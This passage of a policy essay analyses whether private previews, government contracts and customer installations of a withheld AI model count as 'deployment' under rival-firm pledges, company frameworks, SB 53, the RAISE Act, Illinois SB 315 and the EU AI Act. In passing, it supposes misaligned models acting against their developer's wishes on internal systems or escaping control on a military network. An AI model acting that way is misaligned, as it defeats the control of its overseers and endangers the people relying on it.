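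**Other companies' wording.** In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies. Google DeepMind once had the wording that best suits this view. Its framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without mitigation. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, an argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In February 2025, Google DeepMind announced that "general availability deployment" would go ahead only if the responsible governance body approved the safety case. Read literally, this left the company free to supply selected customers before approval.

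By September, Google DeepMind (2025) had changed its description to safety case reviews "prior to external launches", and it was extending them to large-scale internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. A preview for twenty companies is external. Someone could still argue that it isn't a "launch", but that argument is much weaker than the one the February wording allowed.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed to evaluating every frontier model it planned to deploy outside the company, along with significant agents that only its own staff would use. A model released to twenty partners would count as an external deployment, so OpenAI would have to evaluate it, although the evaluation might conclude that the short customer list makes the model safe enough.

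Under the first version of its Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, Meta would not release a model that it judged to be high-risk. "Release" seems to be the word most favorable to the wording argument, but the framework also limited access to a core research team until Meta had reduced the risk, which ruled out supplying any customer.

China's Interim Measures on generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Article 2 explicitly exempts organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A model that a few companies used only internally would seem to fall outside the measures, but they would probably cover it if one of those companies built it into a public app.

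The Chinese rule shows that "the public" is a workable boundary and that drafters can easily write the word when they mean it. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised not to deploy certain models "at all", so the narrow reading requires adding the words "to the public". Of the texts discussed here, only the Chinese measures and Google DeepMind's February 2025 announcement clearly support that reading. The wording argument is plausible for a pledge that mentions release or availability, but fairly weak for one that just says "deploy".

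### The argument from purpose

The purpose argument is based on the reason for a pledge rather than its wording. Developers promise to withhold models to avoid some harm. If a restricted deployment doesn't cause that harm, or helps to prevent it, the deployment arguably serves the pledge's purpose.

Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, set out part of the reasoning in *Structured access* (2022). Debates about risky AI research had mostly been about what to publish and what to keep secret. Shevlane pointed out that a model is also a tool, which people can use without having a copy. A developer that hosts the model can limit what users do with it, giving them its safe capabilities while keeping the dangerous ones out of general reach. Shevlane thought this worked best through the cloud, because developers have much less control over software that runs on a user's own hardware.

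Structured access, in Shevlane's sense, can be open to anyone who signs up, as ChatGPT is. People who hold this view take from him the idea that access comes in degrees, so a developer can match the degree of access to the danger instead of having to give access to everyone or no one.

Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made a more specific case in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). For models that can find and exploit software flaws, they proposed "differential access", in which developers shape who gets these abilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. Their three approaches were to promote access, manage it, or deny it by default. Even under the strictest approach, they wanted developers to give some defenders priority, so that those defenders could prepare for adversaries to get similar tools.

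The argument depends on defenders needing more time than attackers. An attacker who finds one flaw in a widely used program can exploit it the same day. The program's maintainers have to find the flaw, write a fix, test it and persuade perhaps millions of users to install it. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers can exploit flaws while the maintainers are still working. A few weeks' head start lets the maintainers do some of that work first.

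Withholding the model from everyone would give defenders no head start, and another developer might soon release something similar. A strict no-deploy pledge could then leave people less safe than a preview would. This is the strongest argument for the view, and it was roughly Anthropic's reason for limiting Mythos Preview to partners working on cyber defense.

Anthropic had worked out a general version of this idea well before Mythos. From October 2024 until it rewrote its policy in February 2026, it had a special rule for "trusted users" of models that needed its ASL-3 protections. These stronger safeguards were meant for models that could, for instance, significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

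Anthropic could give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards without the red-teaming it required for general access. To do so, it had to establish criteria for when such sharing was appropriate and demonstrate that other controls, such as vetting and monitoring users, keeping logs and having a plan for incidents, gave "equivalent levels of assurance". If a model ran on a partner's systems, Anthropic separately had to document how it would still meet the standard.

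In a non-binding plan from October 2024, Anthropic said it would vet potential partners by assessing their overall trustworthiness and how beneficial their intended use was (Anthropic, 2026). By May 2025 it was also considering "tiered access controls or phased deployments" for models with advanced cyber abilities. This was eleven months before Project Glasswing, so Anthropic did not invent the approach to justify selling a model it had decided to keep from the public.

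"Equivalent levels of assurance" is a demanding standard if taken seriously, because the developer has to replace every safeguard it removes with something as good. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed a similar idea, "trust-based access", among the possible safeguards against malicious users. Both companies treated the choice of users as one protection among several. A developer that meets such a standard can argue that the condition for withholding the model no longer holds for those users.

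The argument from a pledge's purpose is much stronger if the pledge is meant to prevent misuse than if it is meant to prevent misalignment. When Anthropic revised its security rules in May 2025, it explained that the chemical and biological threats it had in mind involved large numbers of users with access to unguarded models. Limiting access to twenty vetted companies largely removes that threat, if the vetting works.

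Misalignment is different because the danger comes from the model, so a customer's honesty doesn't remove it. In its current policy, Anthropic associates the risk with AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. It expects this to apply mostly inside AI companies for now, and later perhaps within governments. A defense agency could therefore be a very trustworthy customer and still be a very bad place to put a model whose goals are uncertain. The forum post on Mythos similarly described Glasswing's launch partners, whose software runs much of the internet, as close to the worst possible recipients of a potentially misaligned model, though it did not put much weight on this particular threat.

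Limiting access may still help somewhat. When Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available to everyone, it judged that the alignment risk was still very low but acknowledged that general availability had opened new pathways to harm. A deployment to fewer users presumably opens fewer of them. But if firms A and B made their pledge because they feared a misaligned model, A can't justify a deployment simply by showing that its customers mean well.

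### Previews that don't end

One objection is that a preview can last indefinitely. A developer could promise not to deploy a model, then sell it to selected customers for years while calling the arrangement temporary.

The record of the Mythos models is a partial answer to this. On May 28, 2026, seven weeks after Glasswing began, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that the company had made "swift progress" on the safeguards it needed for a wide release. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the model passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. In this case, the restricted period seems to have given Anthropic time to build the safeguards for a wide release.

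Anthropic still restricted direct access to a later model, Mythos 5.1, to vetted users, but it used the model's capabilities in Claude Security, a product open to all customers on its Enterprise plan. Many businesses could therefore benefit from the model without direct access to it, which makes it harder to say who is "selected".

Someone who relies on the purpose argument can accept all this, because if a capability stays dangerous, the restriction should stay too. The wording argument is harder to defend, since it is plausible only if restricted access is like a preview, and a preview is supposed to come before a release. A manufacturer that sells fighter jets only to governments is still selling them. Similarly, a model that 200 customers have paid to use for a year or two is better described as a product than as a preview.

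A time limit on previews would help. Firms A and B could agree that a preview may last ninety days, after which the developer must withdraw the model or get the other firm's consent to continue. They would have to write the limit into the pledge, since neither "deploy" nor "preview" implies a particular number of days.

### Who decides which customers are trusted

The developer chooses its trusted customers and also earns money from them, so a bank that offers a large contract may look more trustworthy than a university that wants the model for free. Under Anthropic's 2024 plan, the company itself would judge both the partner and the proposed use.

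Outside analysts have made related criticisms. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that Anthropic sets the scope and sensitivity of the models' guardrails "without any real public governance structure". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the version Google DeepMind published in April 2026, welcomes the framework's tighter security standard but finds that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited external accountability.

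Defenders of restricted access can fairly reply that somebody has to choose who gets access, and that the developer knows the most about the model. Governments have also begun to take part in these decisions. Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government, according to Axios, and OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview at the Trump administration's request. Government involvement makes a developer less likely to choose purely for profit, but it does little to reassure rivals, particularly those in other countries or those the government doesn't favor.

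A better reply would be to publish the criteria in advance and have an outsider check the choices. Anthropic's current arrangements do this only in part. The officer who reviews deployment partnerships works for the company. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but this review does not cover "substantive outcomes". A reviewer might confirm that the officer had examined a contract without judging whether the customer should have been given the model.

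### The rival who read the pledge more strictly

The objection most relevant to the running example is that firm B has been misled. B understood the pledge to cover all outside customers and turned some away, while firm A read it more narrowly, served customers of its own, and gained revenue and experience.

A can reply that B agreed to the same vague text and could have asked for a definition. This reply has some force between two companies with lawyers, but what A believed at the time also matters. The philosopher William Paley proposed in 1785 that a promise binds in the sense that the promiser believed the other party understood it. By this test, if A knew that B assumed the strict reading and said nothing, A is bound by that reading even if the wording allows a looser one. If A sincerely assumed that both firms were talking about public release, there was a misunderstanding but no bad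 faith.

Readers sometimes take developers' commitments more strictly than the developers later want. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post about Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, recalled employees saying in almost every conversation that the old policy was an explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the rewrite broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. These complaints were about Anthropic weakening its policy rather than reading an unchanged text narrowly, but the harm to anyone who relied on the stricter version is similar.

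Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, later made the general argument that companies should honor their thresholds even in cases that they think "should not count", because a company in a hurry to release a model will tend to find reasons why its case is an exception. He accepted that companies may relax a rule given good evidence, but thought the bar should be much higher than it is, above all when a decision is pending. His concern applies to Firm A, which has twenty customers waiting.

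The best answer defenders of restricted access can give is disclosure. Firm A could tell Firm B how it reads the pledge before the first customer gets the model, so that B can object, renegotiate or start its own preview. When Anthropic replaced its firmer commitments in February 2026, it at least published its reasons on the day the new policy took effect (Anthropic, 2026).

Some customers will insist on secrecy, but A may still be able to disclose that an arrangement exists. Anthropic allows itself to cut material from its public Risk Reports for reasons such as national security and confidential contracts, but promises to disclose that it has made each cut. A could tell B that it had one confidential deployment without naming the customer. If A is unwilling to say even this much, it probably suspects that B would call the deployment a breach, which makes it hard to believe that A thought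 the two firms shared the narrow reading.

### How this view judges firm A

Under the wording argument, firm A has kept its pledge in all four cases, because it chose the evaluator, the twenty companies, the defense agency and the bank, and nobody else can sign up. It doesn't matter that the bank has a copy of the weights, because the argument concerns only who can get the model, not how much control A keeps. The answer would probably change if the bank built the model into its phone app, since members of the public would then be using it.

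The purpose argument applies differently to each recipient. Access for the evaluator is the easiest to justify, because testing helps A find out how dangerous the model is. The preview for twenty companies is acceptable if A has vetted them, monitors their use and can cut them off, and the case for it is strongest if they use the model to fix flaws in widely used software. If they use it to write marketing copy, the preview doesn't improve safety, and A would have to show that its controls keep the risk as low as the pledge requires.

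The deployment to the defense agency is harder to judge, because any "equivalent" assurance would have to come from the agency's own controls, which A mostly can't inspect. A would have a better case if it had negotiated to run its own safeguards on the classified network, and a worse one if the pledge was meant to guard against misalignment.

The purpose argument does not support the bank's installation unless A can show that the technical restrictions it built in are very hard to remove. The bank runs the model on its own hardware, where A cannot monitor it, and Shevlane thought this kind of arrangement gave developers the least control. To defend the deal, A can rely on little except the pledge's wording.

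## The view that any use by an outside customer is deployment

On this view, if firm A has promised firm B not to deploy a model, it breaks that promise as soon as one outside customer uses the model for anything other than testing. It does so however carefully it chose the customer, and even if the public can't get the model.

People who read pledges this way can cite recent laws that define deployment broadly. They can also point out that rivals exchange pledges because neither wants to hold back while the other wins customers. Some would also count a developer's use of its own model as deployment.

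### Deployment in three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law specifically about the safety of frontier models. The law defines these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning.

Under the law's definition, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it "available to a third party" to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model.

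One customer is enough for deployment under this wording. The definition doesn't mention the public, set a minimum number of users or require payment. It also includes copying and modification, so firm A would deploy its model by giving the bank the weights for the bank's own purposes, even if the bank had not yet run them.

However, the definitions don't specify who counts as a "third party". They do define an "affiliate", roughly as a company under common control with the developer, but use the term only to add up revenue. A developer that shared a model with a sister company could therefore argue that it hadn't deployed it.

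SB 53 requires developers to post a transparency report on their websites before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one (California Legislature, 2025).

Every report must give the model's release date, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and the languages and types of output it supports. It must also include the developer's website and a way for people to get in touch. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to add summaries of four things:

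- their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning roughly the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved;
- the other steps they took to follow their own safety framework.

A developer may put all of this in a system card. The developer doesn't have to name its customers or say how many it has, so the card for a model that went to one bank might look much like the card for a public product.

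Developers may also redact a report where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These provisions don't appear to let a developer skip the report because the customer wants the deal kept secret.

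The law's definition clearly covers private customers, but someone who favors the narrower reading could reply that the required contents suit a public product, since a private installation at a bank has no obvious "release date". *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for its hearing on the bill, similarly described the duty as a transparency report "for each released model". When a law defines a word, though, the definition normally prevails over a summary or an awkward item in a list.

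New York nearly enacted a legal version of a no-deploy pledge. The Future of Privacy Forum reported that the RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have prohibited developers from deploying frontier models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, which she signed on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

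In the version the New York State Assembly (2026) considered, the amendment replaced the original article with one much closer to California's law and removed the ban on risky deployments. The new article defines "deploy" in the same words as California's law, with the same exception, so supplying a model to one customer again counts as deployment. The act applies to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

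Cloud providers and contractors that only host or pass on someone else's model are not "frontier developers" under the New York law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. If firm A supplied its model to an agency through a cloud company, firm A, not the cloud company, would have to publish the report.

Illinois followed with SB 315, now the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its definition differs from California's only by adding the word "researching" to the exception, which covers access mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating" the model. The addition probably helps a university that wants to study how the model works, but it shouldn't help a drug company that uses the model to study proteins, because that company isn't researching the model.

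Illinois requires nearly the same transparency report as California and permits nearly the same redactions. It adds an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028, and the auditors will be able to see unredacted versions of what the developers published.

Three states use the same definition, but this is limited evidence of wide agreement because the later two largely copied the first. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a shared "regulatory template". The three laws are more accurately counted as one considered definition that two other legislatures found acceptable.

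### Placing a model on the EU market

The EU separately reached a similar result using different terms. In the AI Act, a "deployer" is the person or body that uses an AI system, not the company that supplies it. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, defines "making available on the market" as supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Placing on the market" means doing so for the first time, which makes a developer a "provider" with legal duties.

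EU product law has long used the word "market" to cover more than products on general sale. *The Implementation of the General Product Safety Regulation* (2026), from EDANA, a trade association for makers of nonwoven fabrics, reproduces the relevant parts of the Commission's "Blue Guide" to product rules. Under the guide, placing a product on the market requires an offer or agreement, which can be spoken, between at least two people or organizations, so a single buyer is enough. A sale, loan, lease or gift can qualify, even if nobody hands over a physical object.

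In guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) applied this approach to general-purpose models. Its examples of placing a model on the market include offering it through a programming interface or a cloud service, and copying it onto "a customer's own infrastructure". It also counts a model as placed on the market when a developer first makes it available to a single company that will build it into something else. The Commission notes that its examples must still be assessed case by case.

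The European test is narrower than the American ones in some respects, because it covers only commercial supply that reaches the EU market. If firm A gave its model only to American companies, A would not have placed it on the EU market. That could change if one of those companies built the model into a product and sold the product in Europe, unless A had clearly ruled out European distribution and use.

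The EU AI Act makes an exception for research, development and prototyping before a model reaches the market. Its explanatory text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, limits the exception to models used for the "sole purpose" of these activities. California's exception requires only that they be the "primary purpose", so a customer that mostly tests a model but also does some paid work with it might qualify for California's exception but not Europe's.

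The guidelines also bear on the claim that a restricted deployment is harmless if the customers are carefully chosen. Developers of the most capable models can ask the Commission not to classify those models as posing "systemic risk". But the Commission won't accept the argument that precautions have removed the risk, because it sees them as part of how the developer manages a risk the model still poses. Limiting access to a few vetted customers would presumably count as a precaution too.

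### From a law to a promise

None of these laws settles what firm A promised firm B. California's definitions apply "for purposes of this chapter", and people can use a word differently in a contract or a pledge. It would be reasonable to define "deploy" more broadly in a reporting law than in a pledge not to deploy, because too broad a definition in the law makes a developer publish an unnecessary report, while too broad a definition in a pledge between rivals may leave a hospital without a useful model.

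Even so, the laws affect what a company can plausibly say it meant. The Seoul commitments date from May 2024, more than a year before SB 53 became law, so the signatories can't have had its definition in mind. But Anthropic's current promises to delay "deployment" are in a policy it rewrote in February 2026, and the California committee's analysis from September 2025 lists the company among SB 53's supporters. Anthropic therefore had good reason to know that a law it had backed counted supplying one customer as deployment, yet it didn't write a narrower definition into its policy.

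The laws could also turn some voluntary pledges into legal duties. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer put a no-deploy pledge in that framework, breaking the pledge could presumably bring a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first failure to follow a framework and $3 million for each later one. A court would have to decide what "deploy" meant in the pledge, and would naturally look first to the definition in the same law. No court appears to have faced this question yet.

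### What a rival loses

The other argument for this view is based on firm B's reasons for agreeing to the pledge. B gave up the chance to sell its best model because A did the same, though B may well also fear what a very capable model could do. If A then supplies twenty companies, a defense agency and a bank, B has kept its pledge without getting the restraint it was promised in return.

The most obvious loss is revenue. Large organizations can spend far more than ordinary subscribers, so even a few can bring in substantial revenue. At the prices Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview, a company that sent a billion tokens a day and received 200 million would owe $50,000 a day. Twenty such customers would bring in about $365 million a year. Few customers may use that much, and running the model costs money, but A could use even a fraction of this sum to train its next model.

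Firm A also gets feedback from customers with difficult work, who find failures that its own staff would miss. A can fix these before B has shown its model to anyone. How much A learns depends on how customers get access to the model. OpenAI could learn a lot from its GPT-5.6 partners, whereas Anthropic couldn't read the prompts sent to Claude Gov. A classified contract may therefore bring a developer plenty of money and standing but fairly little information.

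Influence is harder to measure and may last longest. Customers build software around a model, train their staff to use it and put it through security reviews. Switching can then take months, as the Pentagon found when it had to replace Claude. If the pledge between A and B lapsed after a year, the best customers might already have settled on A's model. A would also have had a year of contact with officials who buy AI and help write the rules for it.

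Firm A gains these advantages even if the public can't use the model. A general release would increase some of them, but Firm B falls behind either way. A pledge that allowed unlimited private sales would restrain the firm that took it more seriously.

This argument applies mainly to joint pledges. When a company promises on its own to withhold a dangerous model, no rival has given up anything in return, so the case for counting private customers must rest on the danger or on the pledge's wording. The argument is also much weaker if A tells B about the preview in advance and B is free to run one too. Neither firm would then have an advantage over the other, although they would have agreed to a weaker pledge than their original one.

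Supporters of giving defenders a head start can object that a strict rule leaves software maintainers without help they need. This is a real drawback, but A and B could address it by writing an exception into the pledge, for example for organizations that maintain critical software, with notice to the other firm and an end date. Because the strict reading makes a firm ask for any exception it wants, B would not have to guess which exceptions A has granted itself, as it does under the loose reading.

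A strict rule is also easier to apply. The purpose argument for restricted access requires someone, usually the company making the sale, to judge every customer. Under the strict rule, they only have to determine whether an outside customer is using the model for its own work, which is simpler, though not always easy.

### Counting the developer's own use

If private customers are a concern because they help A pull ahead, use of the model by A's own engineers may be a bigger concern. A could keep the strict version of its pledge by refusing every customer and still use the model to write code, run experiments and train a better successor.

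METR argued in a January 2025 post that models can be dangerous before public deployment. Someone can steal a model that no customer has used, staff can misuse it, and it can act against its developer's wishes while it works on the developer's systems. A rule that applies only when a product reaches customers comes too late to address these risks.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, develop this concern into a proposal for reporting. They count a model as internally deployed if it carries out "privileged tasks" inside an AI company, such as researching new models, generating training data or maintaining the systems that train and run the company's models. Other researchers had defined internal deployment as use "exclusively" by the developer. Charnock and colleagues dropped that condition because a model can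 do sensitive work inside the company while outside customers use it too.

Under the older definition, a model would stop being internally deployed as soon as twenty companies joined a restricted preview, even if thousands of the developer's staff were still using it. It might not count as publicly deployed either. Anthropic's rules for its risk reports seem to leave a similar gap for models available only to partners. Under Charnock and colleagues' definition, firm A's model can be internally deployed and available to customers at the same time.

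The paper also cites Anthropic's statements that its staff used Mythos Preview widely late in the model's development, and that the model made them four times as productive on average. A fourfold gain for individual workers doesn't make research four times as fast, since experiments still take time and computing power. But even if the real gain were only a fraction of that, B could lose more ground to A's own staff than to A's twenty customers.

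Charnock and colleagues, though, ask developers to disclose how they use their internal models, not to stop using them. They want developers to report how the models perform, what tasks they do, how long they work without human direction and roughly how many employees can use them. The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted outsiders would see the sensitive details.

Their definition would also work badly as a ban, because the privileged tasks include safety research and model evaluations. If firms A and B promised not to use their models for any privileged task, they couldn't study the models well enough to learn whether it was safe to end the pause.

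On the main view, deployment begins when an outside customer starts using the model, because from then on somebody else relies on it and A earns from it. The stricter group instead considers what the model does and how much depends on it, wherever it runs. A pledge based on that reasoning would need to list forbidden internal uses. Anthropic's planned 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research is a small example of a restriction on internal use.

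The American laws mostly follow the main view. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they review risks before they decide to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally", wording that would make little sense if deployment already included internal use. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from public disclosure, which the California committee's analysis lists among the changes lawmakers made in response to the bill's opponents.

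The EU goes a little further. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the guidelines' point that a developer can place a model on the market by using it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights. If A used its withheld model to run the safety filter for its public chatbot, the model might count as placed on the market even though no customer sent it a prompt. Ordinary research use probably wouldn't count.

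### Previews, mixed uses and special versions

The main view depends on a workable distinction between testing a model and using it, which developers have an incentive to blur. A company that wants to supply customers without breaking its pledge can call the arrangement a "research preview" and ask for comments.

Calling the access a preview shouldn't decide whether it is deployment. The California definition depends on the main purpose of the access, but doesn't specify whether that means the developer's purpose or the customer's. Firm A could say that it opened the preview to improve the model, which might count as "developing" it, while all twenty companies joined to get work done. If A's stated purpose were enough, the exception could cover almost any preview that collects feedback.

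Outsiders could instead look at the terms of the deal to tell evaluation from use. An evaluator normally follows a test plan and reports its findings to the developer, and may be paid for the work. A customer pays for access, chooses its own tasks and keeps the results. OpenAI priced the GPT-5.6 preview like an ordinary product, so by these signs it was mostly use.

The early weeks of Mythos Preview are harder to classify. Some Glasswing partners were using the model weeks before Anthropic's risk discussion of April 7, 2026, and SB 53 had been in force since January. Their access fell within the law's exception if they were mainly finding out what the model could do, but if they were mainly securing their own software, it was a deployment and a transparency report was due by the time they started. SB 53's definition doesn't contain the word "public", so the forum debate about whether this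 access was public wouldn't matter under the law.

Some customers both test a model and use it for their work. A national laboratory might test a model for dangerous knowledge of chemistry and also use it to plan experiments. California's standard would depend on which activity was the main one. The main activity can also change if a customer keeps using the model after a trial. The most natural reading is that deployment begins when work overtakes testing, but nobody outside the customer's organization would notice when that happened.

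Firms A and B could avoid this by adopting a stricter standard than California's. They might agree that evaluation access ends once the customer relies on the model's output in its own operations. The laboratory could then run as many tests as it liked, but using the model to plan a real experiment would count as deployment. This standard would occasionally count a harmless use as deployment, but the two firms would not have to argue about percentages.

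On the main view, supplying Claude Gov, a version of Claude adapted for government, was plainly deployment, because government agencies used it for their work. Whether such a deployment would break a pledge depends on which models the pledge covers. If the public version is below the capability line and the government version differs only in refusing less often, the government version is probably below the line too, and the developer may supply it. If further training gives the government version abilities that put it above the line, the developer can't justify deploying it by pointing to the weaker public version.

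SB 53 leaves much of this judgment to developers. A substantially modified model needs a new transparency report, but large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide what is substantial. A developer could conclude that removing some refusals was a minor change, even though refusals may be the most important safeguard for a model with dangerous knowledge.

A government might instead adapt the model on its own. Under the EU guidelines, a customer becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes are significant, which the Commission roughly defines as requiring more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few customers would use nearly that much, so Firm A would usually remain responsible for the model it had supplied, even if the customer's version behaved very differently.

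### How this view judges firm A

On this view, Firm A broke its pledge by giving the twenty companies, the defense agency and the bank access to the model, but not by giving the evaluator access. Careful vetting may make the breach less dangerous, but it is still a breach. The stricter group would also count it as a breach if A's staff had used the model for substantial work of their own.

The table applies the legal definitions to the same four recipients, assuming the model is large enough for the laws to cover it. In the EU column, each recipient is in the EU and is the first there to get the model.

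| Recipient | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator | Not deployment, because the main purpose is evaluation | Not deployment, even if the evaluator also does research on how the model works | Probably not placing on the market, if testing is the only purpose |
| Twenty companies in a preview | Deployment, starting with the first company that uses the model mainly for its own work | Deployment; the exception for research covers studying the model, not the companies' own projects | Placing on the market, starting with the first company that gets commercial access |
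| Defense agency | Deployment, if the agency counts as a third party, as it would in ordinary usage | Deployment, on the same assumption | The supply fits the definition, but the Act excludes purely military uses |
| Bank with its own copy | Deployment, because the bank can use, copy and modify the model | Deployment, for the same reason | Placing on the market; the Commission lists copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as an example |

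## The view that national security use should be treated separately

On this view, Firm A's contract with the defense agency differs from its other deals because a state can make demands that a bank can't. Two firms can promise each other to withhold a model from businesses and the public, but the promise doesn't cover military and intelligence work. They could write that exemption into the pledge. Firm A could also argue that the exemption was implicit from the start, because no company can promise to withhold something its government may demand.

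### Reasons for an exemption

Governments are unlikely to let a private promise limit their defense. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 5, 2026) makes it US policy to get the most advanced models to national security staff "without delay". An agreement between two companies gives officials no obvious reason to wait. They may also worry that foreign armed forces, which have promised nothing, will use comparable models while their own forces go without.

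A state can also pressure developers to supply it. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defense orders first. It is much less clear whether the president could use the act to obtain a model that its developer has decided not to sell to anyone.

Another reason to treat national security use separately is secrecy. An intelligence agency that uses a model to find weaknesses in an adversary's network can't announce it, because the adversary would fix them. A firm that had to tell another firm about every deployment might be unable to serve such an agency legally. But secrecy is a stronger reason to keep the details confidential than to allow the deployment, since a firm that supplied no agency would have no such details to protect.

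Officials also need to know what the strongest models can do. If a model can break into a power company's systems, the people who defend those systems should find out before criminals have something similar. The British defense think tank RUSI criticizes the American approach, but its paper *Gatekeeping the Frontier* accepts that government access is neither new nor necessarily illegitimate. But officials can learn most of what they need to know about the models through evaluation access, which a strict pledge already allows. The case for letting a defense agency use the model in its daily work therefore depends mainly on what states will tolerate and what their adversaries are doing.

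### What the EU AI Act leaves out

European law already treats military use separately. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, quotes Article 2(3), which excludes AI systems from the Act insofar as they are sold, supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether a ministry or a private contractor is involved.

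The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* gives the reasons. International law is a more suitable framework for lethal force and other military activities, and the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The recital also explains what happens when a system has more than one use:

- If a company supplies a system only to an army, the Act doesn't apply.
- If the army's system later goes to the police or an aid agency, even temporarily, the Act applies. Whoever uses it for the new purpose must make sure it complies.
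- If a company supplies a system for both military and civilian purposes, the system must comply, but the army's own use stays outside the Act.
- If an army adopts a system built for civilians, its military use is outside the Act.

The exclusion therefore depends on purpose, so a developer can't exempt a commercial product from the Act by selling one copy to a defense ministry. Vogiatzoglou expects that some companies serving both national security agencies and the police would have to build two versions of a product, which may not be profitable.

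The boundary is hard to apply. EU case law defines national security and public security in similar terms, distinguishing them largely by how serious and immediate the threat is. Vogiatzoglou points out that a company can't know how serious or immediate a threat will be when it puts a system on the market. Civil society groups fear that governments will stretch the exclusion to cover activities such as border management. The exclusion may also conflict with a 2020 ruling in which the EU's highest court limited a similar exception to purely governmental activity. The political scientist Justinas Lingevičius warns in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* that the line between civilian and military AI is "increasingly blurred".

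The military exclusion in Article 2(3) also leaves developers of general-purpose models uncertain, because it refers only to AI "systems", roughly models together with the software that makes them usable. Article 2(8), in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, a law firm's copy of the text, exempts research and testing on "AI systems or AI models" before they reach the market, so the drafters evidently could have named models in Article 2(3) too. A developer that supplied a defense ministry with only a model, without the surrounding software, might therefore still have a model provider's duties, although a court could well read the exclusion more broadly.

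### What California leaves out

California's exclusion is narrower than it may first appear. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes a foreseeable and material risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The California Assembly committee's analysis shows that legislators added this exclusion while the bill was under debate.

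When a developer assesses catastrophic risks, the exclusion lets it leave out the harm that a lawful military operation might do with its model. The exclusion doesn't change the definition of "deploy", so giving a new frontier model to a federal agency for its work is still deployment, and the developer still has to publish a transparency report. The exclusion also doesn't cover unlawful federal activity or anything a state or foreign government does.

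Risks that arise from the model itself probably remain covered too. If a model escaped its user's control on a military network, it would be odd to call the escape an activity of the government. SB 53 also requires developers to report incidents in which loss of control of a model causes death or injury, with no exception for federal users. Developers have 15 days to report after discovering an incident, but a developer that can't see into a classified network may never discover it.

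Under a separate clause, which may matter more for secrecy, the act doesn't apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If such a contract prohibited the developer from revealing that a model existed, the developer would presumably not have to publish a report on it. A bank can't get the same exemption through a confidentiality clause in its own contract. The exemption might not cover a developer that supplies an agency through a contractor, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, because the agency's contract may then be with the contractor.

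Neither the EU law nor the California law supports a blanket exemption for government customers. Under the EU law, exemption depends on the purpose of each use. The California law excludes one kind of risk and gives way to federal contracts only where there is a real conflict. Two firms that wanted an exemption in their pledge could copy either approach.

### The June order and memorandum

Until June 2026, American developers mostly decided for themselves who could use a restricted model. The government then began to take part in those decisions.

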